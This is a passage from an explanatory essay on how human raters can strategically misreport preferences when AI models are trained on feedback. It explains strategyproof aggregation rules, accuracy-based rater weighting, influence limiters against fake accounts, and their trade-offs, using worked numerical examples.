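With honest ratings, the accurate style wins by 0.99 to 0.1. If Ana pretends to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, the other style wins because it appears to be worth 0.995, though its true value is still 0.1, all of it to Ana. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the feature the liar really wants can be as rare as you like, so the chosen model can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

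This example works only if the other raters have weak preferences. If each of the ten cared about accuracy as much as Ana cares about jokes, the accurate style would be worth 9.9 and her lie would fail. A developer could rescale everyone's weights to the same overall strength, but that would ignore real differences in how much people care, and it wouldn't stop Ana's lie about warmth. Her false weights of 1 and −1 would become 0.71 and −0.71, and the dry style would still win, by 0.53 to 0.50.

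### What a strategyproof rule gives up

A developer could remove the incentive to lie by picking one rater at random and training the model to suit that person. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a rater's report counts only when that rater decides the outcome. But this rule ignores compromises. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite style, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, but all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. The shared second choice would give the group a total value of almost 10, while random selection always produces someone's favourite, for a total of about 1.

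Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can avoid losses of this size in the worst case. With k raters, such a rule can then achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof turns the choice of a model into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. By this theorem, if voters can have any preferences and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules without randomness let one fixed person decide. A rule with randomness can also draw lots between letting one person decide and holding a contest between two fixed options, but both of those options might be nearly worthless to everyone.

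More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even if the developer knows exactly what each rater's reports imply. But the limit describes the worst case, and when raters mostly want the same things, following one chosen at random may produce a good model.

Payments offer another way around the theorem. A common approach charges each participant for the loss their report causes others. Ana's lie about warmth causes Ben a loss of 0.5, so she would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun et al., 2025) studies payment rules for training a language model on several parties' preferences, and finds that honesty remains approximately the best choice when the reports contain errors. Such payments might suit companies that share the cost of a model, but it is hard to imagine a contractor paying to rate outputs.

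### Why a median resists exaggeration

If raters want different amounts of a single quality, and each prefers a result closer to their own ideal, a developer can combine their ratings by taking the median. Suppose three raters want an AI's replies to score 3, 5 and 7 respectively for bluntness, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 (all honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 10 (the bluntest rater exaggerates) | 6 | 5 |
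| 3, 5, 4 (the bluntest rater reports too little) | 4 | 4 |

The rater who wants 7 can pull the mean closer to 7 by reporting 10, but this doesn't change the median. They can change the median only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 7.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features at once. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable.)

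1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If raters could report their weights directly, this method would be exactly strategyproof under the assumptions of the proof. Because it has to estimate them from a limited number of choices, errors can occasionally give a weight the wrong sign, and a rater might gain a little by exaggerating to prevent that. The most anyone can gain is proportional to

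κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ (kappa) is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The comparisons have to cover bad behaviour as well as good, because a lie could push the model towards either. Exaggerating in the direction of one's true preference doesn't weaken the guarantee on the model's quality.

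That guarantee limits how far the model falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

√(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n)

where κ\* measures how well the data cover only the best behaviour. The second part grows with the number of raters. To keep it the same while going from 10 raters to 100, each rater would have to compare 100 times as many pairs. The first part shrinks only as raters become numerous relative to features. A language model may represent each answer with thousands of features, while OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

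### When the median fails

The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. In real answers, features often conflict, since a short reply can't include every detail, and raters can then manipulate the median by misreporting.

Suppose a third rater, Cal, joins Ana and Ben, and the developer again has to choose between the balanced and dry styles. This time Ana's weights for detail and warmth are 1 and 0.4, Ben's are 0.6 and 1, and Cal's are 0.6 and 0.2. The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so the balanced style wins by 0.50 to 0.45. But Ana slightly prefers the dry style. If she reports a warmth weight of 0 instead of 0.4, the median for warmth falls to 0.2 and the dry style wins by 0.45 to 0.40.

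Honest raters can also lose out under a median, because a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% love it, with a weight of 0.9. The average weight is 0.2, so adding the feature would increase the total value to raters, but the model will avoid it because the median is −0.1. Adding more raters with the same mix of views doesn't help. The model therefore approaches the best one as the group grows only if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average.

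The support for the method comes from proofs rather than trials with raters. The proofs assume that an answer's value is a weighted sum of known features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated cases for future work.

### Letting customers decide who was right

A developer who keeps the same raters for months can learn whose ratings to trust. In Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer trains a model on the weighted average. Customers then use the model, and their experience shows which answer they prefer. After each round, the developer updates every rater's weight:

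new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the customers' choice, which counts as 1 or 0. The constant α (alpha) controls how quickly mistakes reduce a rater's influence.

Raters minimize their expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer answer A. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25. The higher error from exaggerating reduces the rater's future influence.

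All raters start with a weight of 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. After 100 updates, a rater with an average squared error of 0.1 has a weight of 0.30, and one with an error of 0.3 has a weight of 0.03. The more accurate rater has more than eleven times as much influence.

Hao and Duan judge a rule by its regret, which is its total error minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. Their rule's total regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An ordinary average keeps giving raters equal weight, whatever their past accuracy. If one of two raters is always certain and right while the other always says 50%, the average misses by 25 percentage points in every round.

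The median does no better in this model, even though it resisted exaggeration in the bluntness example. Raters in that example wanted the result to be close to their own ideal, whereas Hao and Duan's raters want the platform to use their report. A rater with an unusual opinion will never be the median if they report it, so they move towards what they expect others to say. This strategic conformity can lead the whole group to settle on a number that none of them believes.

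Hao and Duan's rule avoids that because it compares raters with customers, not with each other. If four raters give A an 80% chance and a fifth gives it 30%, and customers prefer B, the fifth has a squared error of 0.09 and the others 0.64, so the fifth gains influence relative to the rest. Dawid and Skene's method and the residual weighting proposed for Community Notes lack this outside evidence, so they could have treated the same dissent as a sign of unreliability.

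Customers are an imperfect standard. They may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and a rater who represents a small group of them will often appear to be wrong. The developer also needs to know which of the two answers customers would choose, and can't learn that from a thumbs-up on a single reply.

The proof that honest rating is the best strategy also assumes that raters want influence for its own sake and try to maximise their own weight over the whole project. A rater who wants influence to steer the model could rate honestly until the last round and then lie, because there is no future weight to lose. Influence also depends on a rater's share of the total weight, and a rater who tries to maximise that share can sometimes gain slightly by distorting a report. Hao and Duan's simulations don't test these possibilities, because they used randomly generated preferences for both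 raters and customers.

### Starting with almost no influence

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes the influence limiter, a defense against attackers who are willing to sacrifice a good record. It was designed for recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what someone else will like. The limiter tracks how each rating changes the prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse.

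Raters earn credit by improving predictions and lose it by making them worse. The limiter shrinks the effect of each rating so that it can do no more damage than the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do no more than c of net damage in total, regardless of how many of the other raters are honest.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, which gives each new account an allowance of 0.01, measured in squared error. The system thinks a user has a 50% chance of liking an article, and a new rater's praise would normally raise this to 90%. If the user then disliked the article, the squared error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25, so the damage would be 0.56. The limiter lets the new rater raise the prediction only to about 51%. If the user likes the article, the error falls by almost 0.01 and the rater's allowance nearly doubles. After seven such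 successes, the allowance is large enough for the rater to raise a prediction to 90%.

A rater who wants the most influence should rate honestly, because honest ratings improve predictions the most. Copying the consensus earns nothing if the prediction already reflects it. Someone can still build up credit and then use it to do harm, but that harm can only slightly exceed the help they gave first.

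That balance treats all errors alike. An attacker could earn credit on hundreds of unimportant items and use it on the one product they are paid to promote. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so it can miss attempts to distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat, since attackers can often work out how a well-known algorithm will respond to their ratings.

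### The honest information that gets thrown away

This protection also loses information from new honest raters, because the limiter gives them little influence until they have proved themselves. Resnick and Sami show that the information lost from each genuine rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. The growth is this slow because allowances nearly double with each success. In the example, protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only raises the number of successes needed from 7 to 14. The loss is small for someone who rates thousands of items, but someone who leaves after five will have had almost no effect.

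They also prove that no design can avoid this loss in the worst case. At first, an informed rater looks the same as a random guesser who has been lucky, so any system that limits the guesser must also limit the informed rater. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system can stay safe only by ignoring all raters.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) found a similar loss in a simpler setting. In its model, random pairs of people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1.

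If people can't change their names, others can punish them for cheating, so everyone has a reason to cooperate. If new names are free and newcomers are welcome, someone can cheat in every round under a different name and earn 2 points each time. One solution is for established members to cheat newcomers, who have to accept it. A newcomer loses 1 point in a round where an established member would have earned 1. Starting again under a new name therefore means giving up 2 points, while cheating gains only 1, so people who expect to stay keep their names and cooperate.

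These dues apply to honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick prove that when people occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one. If everyone stopped cooperating for good after a single offence, one malicious act or mistake would end cooperation throughout the community.

### What new accounts do to each method

A median offers little protection against fake accounts. In the bluntness example, the rater who wants 7 could open two more accounts and report 10 from both. The reports become 3, 5, 7, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 7.

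Under Hao and Duan's rule, an inaccurate rater would gain a lot by coming back under a new name if people could join midway, which their model doesn't allow. Weights only fall, so after 100 rounds the accurate veteran is down to 0.30, and a newcomer who entered with a weight of 1 would have more than three times as much influence. To prevent this, the developer would have to start newcomers with much less weight, which is a form of dues.

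An entry fee makes new identities expensive, but it also keeps out honest people who expect to gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identity that people can get only once. A trusted organisation would give each person one pseudonym for a particular community, without revealing who they are. A bad record would then stay with its owner.

This works less well when people can sell or lend their identities, as they do in the trade in accounts on AI training platforms. Someone with a ruined record could rent an account with a good one. The rent would act like an entry fee, but it would go to the account's owner, so it wouldn't deter the trade.

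### Do paid raters want to steer the model?

Contractors often don't know what their ratings are for. A comparison might train a model, help choose between two versions or never be used. Ana's lie about warmth worked because she knew which styles the developer could choose and roughly what Ben would say. Without that knowledge, a rater can still exaggerate in favour of answers they like, but they can't tell whether doing so will help.

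Most contractors also have little reason to try to steer the model. Their pay doesn't depend on how it turns out, and each is only one of many raters, as even the contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers recognised. Contractors who mainly want to keep the work have more reason to care about the reviewer's opinion than about how ratings are combined, and a strategyproof rule doesn't change what the reviewer rewards.

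A median also doesn't give raters a reason to work carefully. In the bluntness example, the other two raters report 3 and 5, so the median is 5 if the third rater reports any number from 5 to 10. Someone who doesn't care about the result can click at random without losing anything. A developer who used a median would still need gold questions, repeated comparisons or some other check on effort.

All these models also assume that each rater has a true preference or belief and either reports or misreports it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled opinion on the values that matter most for AI, and make one up from cues in the question. In those cases, a rule that removes the reward for lying can't recover a true preference, because the rater didn't have one.

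The models better fit people with a stake in the outcome, such as partisans rating notes on X or a company's supporters voting on Chatbot Arena. These raters know what their votes do and may not need the platform's pay or approval. They are also volunteers on public websites, where opening another account is usually easier than passing a contractor's identity check. The influence limiter is designed for this situation, but it needs someone whose later ratings can show who was right. In a public vote on which chatbot is best, the only votes available for that check may include the attackers' own.
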